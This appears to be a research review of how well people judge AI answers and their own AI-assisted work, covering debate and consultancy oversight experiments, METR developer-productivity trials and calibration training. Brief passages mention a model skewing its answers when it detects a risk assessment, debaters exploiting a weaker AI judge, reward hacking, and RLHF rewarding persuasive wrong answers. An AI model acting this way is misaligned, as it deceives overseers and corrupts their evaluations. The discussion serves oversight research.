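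Simulated estimates can agree with those of human experts and still be inaccurate. In an earlier comparison that Murray and colleagues describe, the simulated estimates closely matched those of one group of human experts but not those of another. If the two groups contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and we can't tell from the match which one. The language model also learned from text that people like these experts wrote, so it may repeat their mistakes. A simulated panel that reproduced the human answers perfectly would be no better calibrated than the experts, though it would save a lot of money.

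Murray and colleagues found that switching between the two benchmarks used to describe the same AI model changed the simulated estimates by at most 3.6 percentage points. This suggests that the estimates don't depend heavily on the choice of benchmark, but they could be too low with both.

Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, since the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks are being assessed. A model that can tell when it is helping to assess AI risk might distort its answers. Checking its estimates against independent outcomes would help to expose this. When a model is answering, the organizers must choose seed questions whose answers became known only after its training ended, because a model that has already seen the answers will look better calibrated than it is.

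## How well people know when AI is right or helpful

Nobody can yet score a panel's probability of an AI catastrophe, but researchers can score the judgments that people make about AI systems they use. There are three kinds, and someone may be good at one and bad at another:

| Judgment | What the person states | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer right? | A probability for each answer | The share of those answers that are right |
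| How good is the work I did with AI? | An expected score | The actual score |
| How much did AI help? | An estimate, such as time saved | The difference between working with AI and without it |

Only probabilities can be calibrated in the strict sense, while a single expected score can only be too high or too low. Time saved is the hardest to judge, because someone doing a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it.

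### Judging whether an answer is right

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give, but users don't normally see these probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared them with users' confidence in the answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each of 301 participants read 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

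In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the models' normal explanations. The table gives calibration error and discrimination for the models and their users. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins of a calibration curve. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

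| Model | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: users | Discrimination: model | Discrimination: users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 78% | 59% |

On the exam questions, users were mostly overconfident in the models. On the trivia questions, they were almost as well calibrated as GPT-4o, but they could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

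The choice of questions may explain some of the overconfidence. The researchers wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o answered 85% of a large trivia sample correctly but only 63% of the chosen questions, so someone who knew its usual accuracy would have overestimated how well it did on them. This can't explain much of the overconfidence in PaLM 2, which got 51% of all the exam questions right and 50% of the chosen ones. It also doesn't explain why users were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

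In the second experiment, another 179 participants saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence, in about nine words. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at spotting wrong ones. Their discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the shortest.

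The explanations also began with different wording, such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence followed it closely. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's hidden probability, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. In those ratings, users' calibration error was 5 to 11 points lower than with normal explanations, and their discrimination rose to between 65% and 69%.

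That result is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cutoffs between low, medium and high confidence that scored best on the same data. But with GPT-3.5, the average over all the cutoffs they tried was also better than the result with normal explanations. A bigger limitation is that nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording was reliably honest. People might trust such wording more once they had seen it work.

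Judging more accurately when the model was right did not lead participants to better answers. When they answered exam questions with the model's help, they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who can find a better one or pass the question to someone else. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were not noticeably better at judging the model's answers on it.

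These models are old, and newer ones are right more often. If users' confidence stays the same while accuracy rises, their overconfidence will shrink even if they get no better at noticing errors.

### Judges who know less than the system

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. In an early experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people an unreliable chatbot that had knowledge they lacked. One group answered exam questions, and another answered questions about a short story of about 5,000 words that they had five minutes to read.

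| Task | Accuracy alone | Confidence alone | Accuracy with chatbot | Confidence with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 54% | 75% | 80% |
| Short stories | 49% | 38% | 77% | 75% |

People with the chatbot also beat the chatbot alone, which scored at most 66% on the exam questions and 67% on the stories. With the chatbot, people's calibration error doubled on the exam questions, from 6 to 12 points, but fell from 17 to 7 points on the stories.

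The results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one person from each group who had done far better than the others unaided. When the researchers combined the four people's votes on the exam questions, 84 of the combined answers had the maximum confidence of 99%. Only 81% of those were right, so about 16 were wrong, compared with about one if the confidence had been calibrated.

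The gain in accuracy may not show that people can spot a chatbot's errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found that people did worse on the exam questions when they had more than one exchange with the chatbot. They suggest that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the chatbot gets 60% of the others right. This strategy scores

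0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%

without catching a single mistake. If a better chatbot also gets 95% of the person's 40% right, it scores 74% alone, and the person adds only two points.

In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people, including members of a university debate team, played the advisers, who had read a story that the judge had not. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 played the advisers, accuracy did not differ between the two methods.

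The judges stated probabilities and received a base-2 logarithmic score, minus 0.05 points for each extra round. In debates they were fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident when their confidence was high. Such overconfidence can make a judge stop too soon. A judge who is 99% sure expects to lose only 0.08 points by stopping, so another round hardly seems worth the penalty. If that judge is really right 80% of the time, the expected loss is 1.34 points, and another round could be well worth the penalty. In a third of the judges' mistakes in debates, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds.

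*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as advisers and 21 people as judges. The judges differed less in accuracy and Brier score with debate than with consultancy. Consultancy gave much the same results as debate when the consultant argued for the right answer, but when it argued for the wrong one, some judges did far worse than others. An organization that relies on a single adviser therefore depends heavily on who the judge is. Judges also agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so were wrong more often.

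Two more recent experiments give some further support to debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) measured judges' Brier scores before and after they heard the arguments. Debate improved the average from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, well above the 0.25 that judges would get by answering 50% every time. However, debate's advantage in accuracy was more than three times as large among people with mainstream beliefs as among skeptics, who may need correcting most.

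In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known developments in science and technology, with arguments supplied by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after a consultancy.

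The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is still low. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges ending up right, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Weaker AI models had mixed results as judges, and debate made some of them less accurate.

The judges were right more often when they were highly confident. People who had read a debate were right in 61% of all their judgments, and in 75% of those they gave a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a judge who chose 85 wasn't claiming an 85% chance of being right. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the judges were calibrated.

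### Judges who expect the system to be right

An adviser that is wrong half the time is a severe test, and real AI systems are often right much more often than that. People who know this may not look hard for errors. Recchia and colleagues therefore told their participants that a model was correct most of the time, but not always. The questions were about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

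In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions. The model had answered exactly three of the four correctly beforehand. People stated their probabilities, talked to a chatbot and then stated them again. They ended up right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answers. Someone who began at 50% would typically have moved to 82% in favor of the model's answer when it was right, and to 69% when it was wrong. People therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but the conversation still generally moved them towards the model's answer when it was wrong.

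Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. Their Brier scores were worse overall, although an exploratory analysis found that they did better when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues point out that the other group was more confident in the model, which was usually right. If a model is right 75% of the time, someone who gives every answer 75% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.19, but never catches an error. An average score can therefore make an uncritical judge look better than a skeptical one.

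The second study gave people a much better chance to check the model's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4 and then researched it online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems. Again, 75% of the model's answers were right. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This also happened among those who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

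Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. There is a good statistical reason to think the participants misread the evidence. Suppose a search turns up support for 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Finding support should double the odds that an answer is right, and failing to find it should cut them to a third. Searches on wrong answers usually fail, so the average log-odds of wrong answers should go down. If confidence in wrong answers goes up on average, people have given the support too much weight or overlooked evidence against the answer. They may not have been biased towards the AI in particular, because it is hard to know how often a search on an obscure subject will seem to support a wrong answer.

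Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4. The list didn't improve their accuracy, perhaps because specialists considered only about 40% of the questions useful. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers and were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else. Two of the ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study. The group is too small to show that people check better without seeing an AI's answer, but their results are a reason to try asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

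### Confident wrong approvals

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), companies use human ratings to train AI systems. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the company trains the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many ratings, but mistakes that depend on an answer's style don't, because the model can get higher ratings by adopting that style.

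Suppose a model can write in a plain style, in which 80% of its answers are right, or a persuasive style, in which 70% are. Raters approve 90% of right answers in both styles. They approve 40% of wrong plain answers but 80% of wrong persuasive ones. The approval rates are

Plain: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%

Persuasive: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 87%

Training would favor the persuasive style even though it is less accurate. If raters caught wrong persuasive answers as often as wrong plain ones, the persuasive style would earn only 75% approval, and training would favor the plain style.

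Michael and colleagues warn that when raters can't tell true answers from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that something like this has already happened, since people prefer longer explanations, which also make them overconfident. They did not test this idea, and they suggest another possible cause, that a model may simply produce text that fits the answer it has already selected.

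Overconfidence also matters when people certify a system or approve its work. Suppose a company sends an answer to a second reviewer unless the first is at least 95% sure. If the first reviewer wrongly approves an answer with 60% confidence, someone else will look at it, but not if the reviewer is 99% sure. If the company had applied this rule to the combined votes on exam questions above, it would have accepted all 84 of the most confident answers, about a fifth of which were wrong. Raising the cutoff to 98% would have caught none of these errors.

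Replacing human raters might not solve the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes human ratings as expensive and machine ratings as sometimes brittle or exploitable. Carro and colleagues describe a recent experiment in which debates before a weaker AI judge made a model better at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, training with debate reduced reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing what its developers intended.

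### Judging one's own AI-assisted work

When people do a task without help, the quality of the result is a clue to their ability. That clue becomes unreliable when they use AI, because a novice can produce work that looks like an expert's. Someone might also recognize a good answer from a chatbot but not know how many of the answers they accepted were bad.

Fernandes and colleagues tested self-assessment in two preregistered studies, with 246 and 452 participants. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), participants solved logical reasoning problems like those on the US law school admission test, with or without a language model. In the first study, people with AI scored about three points above a benchmark for such problems. But they believed their scores were about four points higher than they were, which is overestimation in Moore and Healy's terms.

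People also overestimate their scores on hard tests without AI, so the overestimation alone doesn't show that AI makes people worse at judging themselves. The studies suggest that doing better with AI doesn't make people's self-assessments accurate.

On many tests, the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. When people used AI, this pattern became much weaker or disappeared. One possible reason is that AI makes people's scores more alike. If everybody submitted the same chatbot's answers, they would all get the same score, and there would be no weak performers to compare with strong ones. So the change could be a statistical effect of the narrower range of scores, even if people judge their own ability the same way as before.

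There seems to be no independent replication of these studies yet. In a related finding, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that students who practiced with unrestricted access to a language model later did worse on an exam without it, but did not recognize the decline. These students misjudged what they could do alone, which is different from misjudging work they had done with AI. For example, a programmer might know that her AI-assisted code works and still overestimate her ability to repair it when the AI can't.

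### Judging how much AI helped

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI saves time. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, so that the two groups of tasks would be similar. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

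For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average results were equivalent to:

| Estimate | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

Outside experts also greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up the work. The size of the measured slowdown is uncertain (19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%), but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving that developers believed they had made.

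The developers hardly changed their minds after months of work, but they had little evidence from their own tasks to go on. Each did only about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI. If the length of tasks typically varies by a factor of two, one developer's comparison of tasks with and without AI has a standard error of more than 30%, so a developer couldn't reliably tell whether AI had made them 20% faster or 20% slower. They could therefore have kept their initial belief without ignoring clear evidence.

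The trial also doesn't show how well calibrated the developers were, since a single estimate of time saved doesn't show how sure they were of it. A developer who expected to save 24% but wouldn't have been surprised by a slowdown made a smaller mistake than one who ruled one out. The 16 developers' errors were probably correlated, since they used the same tools and saw the same publicity about them.

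### METR's 2026 follow-up

The 2025 result applies to early-2025 tools and to developers who knew their projects well. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, including ten from the first. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

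METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who had several AI agents working at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

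A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 out of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60. The true saving is 20%. If developers hold back 20 of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving on the remaining 80 tasks is 12.5%.

METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speedup of about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. It uses assumptions chosen to favor a high figure, so the estimate is better read as a test of how much selection might matter than as a best guess.

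The follow-up makes it unwise to cite the 19% slowdown as the effect of current AI tools, but the developers' original estimates were still wrong. They thought the early-2025 tools had sped up their work, when the tools had slowed it down. It is not known whether developers estimate the effect of newer tools more accurately, because those with the highest expectations of the tools are the most likely to be missing from the data.

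People's estimates of their own speedup have meanwhile become much higher. In a survey by METR (2026), published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, or taking two thirds less time. Reported increases in the value of their work were smaller, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. Even the most favorable end of the interval for the returning developers, 38% less time, is a speedup of only about 1.6 times. Some of the gap could reflect a real difference in speedup, because the survey covered different people and the trial lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

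Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial was under way then, and the developers in it were slower with AI. METR expects gains in speed to be larger than gains in value, so the two results are hard to reconcile unless the respondents did very different work from those developers.

Such estimates matter for safety because METR treats developers' productivity as an important clue to how much AI is speeding up AI research. A laboratory that relied on its staff's impressions could conclude that research had tripled in speed when the true gain was far smaller. It could also miss a real acceleration if it dismissed them all because of the 2025 trial. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR thinks this may be because they remembered earlier gaps between perceived and measured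 productivity. Nobody has measured whether their lower estimates are closer to the truth.

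## How calibration training works and what trials of it found

Forecasters, risk specialists and users of AI can give probabilities that are badly wrong, so organizations that depend on their estimates might want to train them. Calibration training consists of practice on questions with known answers, plus a few mental exercises. Trials show that a short course can reduce overconfidence. It is much less clear whether a course teaches people to separate what they know from what they don't.

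### The techniques

In the basic exercise, trainees answer a batch of questions with probabilities and then see the results. Outcome feedback consists of the right answers. Performance feedback compares trainees' confidence with their hit rate. For example, a trainee might learn that she was right on only 14 of the 20 answers she had called 90% likely, which she could hardly notice from one answer at a time.

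Trainers can also choose which aspect of performance to report. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared outcome feedback with three kinds of performance feedback. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before the last three. Feedback on calibration improved calibration. Kelly and Mandel, however, cite one study in which adding performance feedback to outcome feedback gave no further benefit, and another in which outcome feedback made overconfident people underconfident.

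Feedback from a short test is also noisy. Calibrated Probability Assessments, an online course from the company Hubbard Decision Research, includes tests with 20 true/false questions. The instructors tell trainees that they are not yet calibrated if their expected and actual scores differ by more than two points. A perfectly calibrated trainee who is 75% sure of every answer would fail this check about one time in five. A trainee who is 85% sure of every answer but right only 75% of the time would pass it about six times in ten.

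The equivalent bet helps people find the number that matches their belief. Suppose a trainee says she is 80% sure that a statement is true. The instructor asks her to choose between two imaginary games, one that pays $1,000 if her answer is right and one that pays $1,000 if she spins a wheel with an 80% chance of winning. If she would rather spin the wheel, she is less than 80% sure and should lower her number. If she would rather bet on her answer, she should raise it. She repeats this until she has no preference. Both games have the same prize, so her attitude to risk shouldn't affect the choice. The bet can only uncover what she believes, so someone who is certain of a falsehood will still bet on it every time.

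In a premortem, an exercise from the psychologist Gary Klein, trainees assume that their answer is wrong and explain how that could have happened. An early paper, *Categorical Confidence*, lists feedback and giving reasons against one's own answer among the methods that had made confidence more appropriate. But Kelly and Mandel later pointed out that similar techniques, such as encouraging people to consider alternatives to their best guess, have not done well in tests. The exercise also produces only reasons for doubt, even for trainees who are already underconfident.

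Starting from base rates means first asking how often similar events have happened, then looking at the details of the case. To estimate the chance that a government will fall within six months, a forecaster could first count how often comparable governments fell in that time. Unlike the other techniques, this brings in new information, so it can improve discrimination as well as calibration, provided the forecaster picks a sensible group of cases.

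### One estimate from start to finish

One of the questions in Kelly and Mandel's tests asked for the population of Toronto in 2020, including its built-up surroundings. Suppose a trainee's first thought is 3 million, and that before any training she would have given a 90% range of 2.5 to 3.5 million. Using the steps of the Hubbard course, with a base rate added at the start, she might proceed as follows:

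1. Base rate: she thinks of other large North American cities and reckons that most have between 1 and 10 million people.
2. Wide start: she writes down a range that is almost certainly too wide, from 500,000 to 40 million. The instructors recommend this because people who start with a narrow range tend to widen it too little.
3. Equivalent bet: she tests each end separately at 95%, since a 5% chance of a miss on each side leaves 90% inside. Would she rather win $1,000 if the population is above 500,000, or spin a wheel with a 95% chance of $1,000? She prefers to bet on the population, so she raises the lower end until she has no preference, at 2 million. In the same way, she brings the upper end down to 5 million.
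4. Premortem: she assumes that the answer lies outside 2 to 5 million and asks why. Perhaps she was thinking of the city proper and forgot the suburbs. She raises the upper end to 8 million.
5. Adjustment from feedback: on her last test, 14 of her 20 ranges contained the true value, so her 90% ranges behave like 70% ranges. If her errors follow a bell curve, she needs ranges about 1.6 times as wide. Her current range runs from half of 4 million to twice 4 million. Widening it by that factor on a scale of ratios gives a third of 4 million to three times 4 million, or about 1.3 to 12 million.

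If the true figure is 6.2 million, her final range contains it, unlike her untrained one. But the final range is much less informative, and she has learned nothing about Toronto apart from the reminder about suburbs.

The last step can also overcorrect. If a trainee scored 14 out of 20 before she learned to do a premortem, the premortem and the adjustment both widen her range to correct the same overconfidence. A trainee who follows every piece of advice could end up underconfident.

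### The first training experiments

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 assessments, with detailed feedback after each session. The trainees improved a good deal, but almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The feedback covered only calibration, and the researchers never told the trainees which answers were right.

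Most of the later practice therefore brought little improvement, which suggests that organizations can keep training short. But people may have learned only that they were overconfident, and they could correct for that quickly by lowering all their probabilities. Learning to recognize which of their answers are likely to be wrong would probably take longer.

*How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), a follow-up study, allows a better test. Three months to a year after their training, 15 of the trainees answered 500 two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as which of two cities has more people. The researchers compared them with 12 untrained people and eight experts (people familiar with calibration research, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff).

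| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average overconfidence | 5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Calibration penalty (lower is better) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given as 100% certain | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group had the best calibration. It claimed certainty less often and was right more often when it did. The eight experts knew that people are usually overconfident and seem to have overcorrected. All of them were underconfident, and as a group they were no better calibrated than the untrained people.

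The last row of the table shows sensitivity, the best measure of skill in the table. The researchers divided the questions into an easy half and a hard half beforehand, according to how far apart the two quantities in each question were. Sensitivity is the difference in a person's average confidence between the two halves, divided by the difference in the person's accuracy. A perfectly sensitive person would score 1. The trained people were no more sensitive than the untrained ones, so they had lowered their confidence without getting better at recognizing hard questions.

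Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that the trained group would be best calibrated on a test where people answered 63% of the questions correctly, and the untrained group on one where they answered about 78% correctly. This test happened to be close to 63%, so the trained group's good calibration may have been partly luck. On an easy enough test, the untrained group might have looked better calibrated.

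The experts were clearly more sensitive, so people can differ in this ability, but this doesn't show that studying calibration improves it. The researchers hadn't tested the experts before they began studying calibration, and they didn't assign people to groups at random.

### Trials in forecasting tournaments

The largest trials come from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers forecast political and economic events, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to receive training or no training.

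The training never took more than an hour. It covered base rates, how much to change a forecast in response to new evidence, averaging independent estimates, using statistical models, the difference between calibration and discrimination, and common biases. In the first year, another group instead took a course on scenarios, in which they questioned assumptions and imagined the best and worst cases. Later versions had quizzes and a section on politics, which covered powerful individuals, institutions and unexpected events.

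| Tournament | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% (probability course), 11% (scenario course) |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These are Brier scores in the original form, which runs from 0 to 2. The paper's summary gives the range of improvement as 6 to 11%, but its results include 12% for the second year. The difference between trained and untrained people was statistically significant every year.

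Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of people who chose to take a course with people who didn't. But the analysis includes only those who forecast on more than 30 questions in a year. If the training discouraged some of the weaker forecasters, the trained group would look better even if its members had learned nothing. The effect persisted when Chang and colleagues adjusted for cognitive ability, so this kind of selection is unlikely to explain all of it. The untrained group also received no substitute course, so some of the gain could come from the encouragement of being taught at all.

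Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, looked at confidence in the first three tournaments. Their data cover 2,860 people and 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions. For each forecast, they took the outcome that the person thought most likely and compared its stated probability with how often such outcomes happened. The volunteers worked alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training:

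| Group | Confidence | Hit rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people who worked alone. About 60% of that change came from lower confidence and the rest from being right more often. In teams, the difference between trained and untrained people was not statistically significant. The benefit seemed to last the whole tournament year, though it faded in earlier experiments that Moore and colleagues describe. Everyone in the tournaments regularly saw their updated Brier scores, which may have helped the benefit last.

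Even the untrained people who worked alone were only 4.3 points overconfident, compared with 9 points in a review of laboratory studies. Training can't explain this difference. The volunteers were well educated and many spent hours a week on their forecasts, so the kind of person who signs up probably matters. Clear questions and regular scoring probably matter too. The trial didn't vary these conditions, so it can't separate their effects.

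Other influences are easier to separate from training:

- Selection. Moore and colleagues left the project's superforecasters out of the analysis. The gains in the table are therefore not due to picking the best people. Cognitive ability predicted accuracy in all four of the tournaments that Chang and colleagues studied, and it did so independently of training.
- Teamwork. Working in a team raised the hit rate by about two points, more than training did. The team members never met and had no purpose except accuracy. Moore and colleagues suspect that this is why they avoided the pressure to agree that often makes groups overconfident.
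- Practice. A year or two of experience did not help by itself. In the second tournament, untrained newcomers and untrained returning forecasters had the same average Brier score, 0.39. Moore and colleagues also found no improvement in calibration with years of participation.

Chang and colleagues found that people who forecast more often on each question were more accurate, and they describe this as practice. But people who update a forecast also use more recent news, so frequent updates may reflect attention rather than learning. Trained people updated more often, especially in the third year, when they averaged 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 in the untrained group. In the first and third years, a small part of the benefit of training came through these extra updates.

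It is hard to say which lessons worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used. Forecasts tagged with comparison classes (base rates) were more accurate, while the lessons on politics had no clear link with accuracy. Using base rates may have improved the forecasts, or better forecasters may have been more inclined to use them.

A smaller trial, described in Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice's *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, tested whether people need a teacher. Over 11 weeks, 153 business students each made 52 forecasts about American college football. The more challenging of the app's exercises took less than 30 minutes and modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. This result comes from comparing students with similar measured characteristics, which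 can't rule out the influence of other differences, such as interest in football. The researchers call the work a proof of concept.

### A commercial course for intelligence analysts

Kelly and Mandel tested the Hubbard course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts with an average of five years of experience. One of the organizations that employed them had used the course and wanted to know whether it worked. The course takes three to four hours and includes six tests, which together have 100 true/false questions and 100 interval questions. Trainees receive outcome and performance feedback.

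About a week before the course, the analysts answered 20 true/false questions and 20 interval questions about the populations of cities. Most took a second test with new questions within a few days of finishing the course. The researchers had matched the two sets of questions using results from an earlier experiment, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a large change.

On the interval questions, where the analysts began overconfident, calibration improved greatly. The average improvement was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes. On the true/false questions, they began underconfident and became significantly more so. Their accuracy on these questions fell from 80% to 76%, which may be due to chance. Since they became more underconfident even as their accuracy fell, their average confidence must have dropped by more than four percentage points.

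Averaged across the two tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but that 1 is the average of two large errors in opposite directions. On the true/false questions, the analysts were underconfident by an average of 12 points over both tests, and by more than that after the course. For the overall average to be 1 point, they must still have been overconfident by about 14 points or more on the intervals. Their 90% ranges therefore contained the true value at most about 76% of the time, even after training.

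The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the lessons. Analysts who took the test twice without a course might also have widened their ranges, though probably by less. After hours of hearing that ranges are too narrow, anyone can raise their hit rate by deliberately widening theirs, and Kelly and Mandel did not score how informative the new ranges were. Because the second test came so soon, the study also doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

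The true/false result is harder to dismiss. The analysts presumably wanted to do well and had just received feedback on 100 true/false questions, yet they moved in the wrong direction. Kelly and Mandel suggest that the training material caused this. The instructors warned much more about overconfidence than about underconfidence, and their scale for rating trainees had two grades of overconfidence, "slightly" and "extremely", but only one of underconfidence.

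Course sellers' own figures are better treated as claims than as findings. Hubbard Decision Research shows its trainees how much earlier groups improved, but such figures, even if accurate, depend on the choice of test. Kelly and Mandel would have found the course highly effective if they had tested only intervals, and harmful if they had tested only true/false questions. They had no financial ties to Hubbard Decision Research, and the Canadian government paid the normal price for the course. The tournament trials are less independent, since the Good Judgment Project designed the training it tested, and a company that grew out of the project now sells a forecasting course.

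### Better self-knowledge or lower confidence

A course could improve calibration by teaching people to monitor their knowledge, so that they become more confident when they have good grounds and less confident when they don't. Or it could make them less confident about everything. On a test where most people start out overconfident, either change would improve their scores.

Suppose a person says 80% for every answer. Half the questions are hard, and she gets 60% of them right. The other half are easy, and she gets 90% right. Two kinds of training would both remove her average overconfidence of five points:

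| | Confidence on hard questions | Confidence on easy questions | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 80% | 0.190 |
| Lower confidence | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Better monitoring | 60% | 90% | 0.165 |

Monitoring improves her Brier score ten times as much as lowering her confidence does, and it will still work when the questions change. If her next test contains only easy questions, a confidence of 75% on every answer will be 15 points too low.

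Testing people where they are underconfident can show whether training improved their monitoring or just lowered their confidence, because better monitoring should make them more confident there. Kelly and Mandel's analysts became less confident, which is the clearest evidence that their course mainly lowered confidence. Another test is whether trainees become more sensitive to difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees were no more sensitive than untrained people, and by the time of that follow-up, the two researchers knew of no training or task design that had improved sensitivity.

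Results from the analysts' second test also suggest poor monitoring. Their ranges contained the true value slightly less often for cities they knew better, perhaps because those ranges were slightly narrower. With good monitoring, the hit rate would have been about 90% for both familiar and unfamiliar cities. The correlations were small, though, and the analysis of hit rates had to leave out 20 analysts whose ranges either all contained the true value or all missed it.

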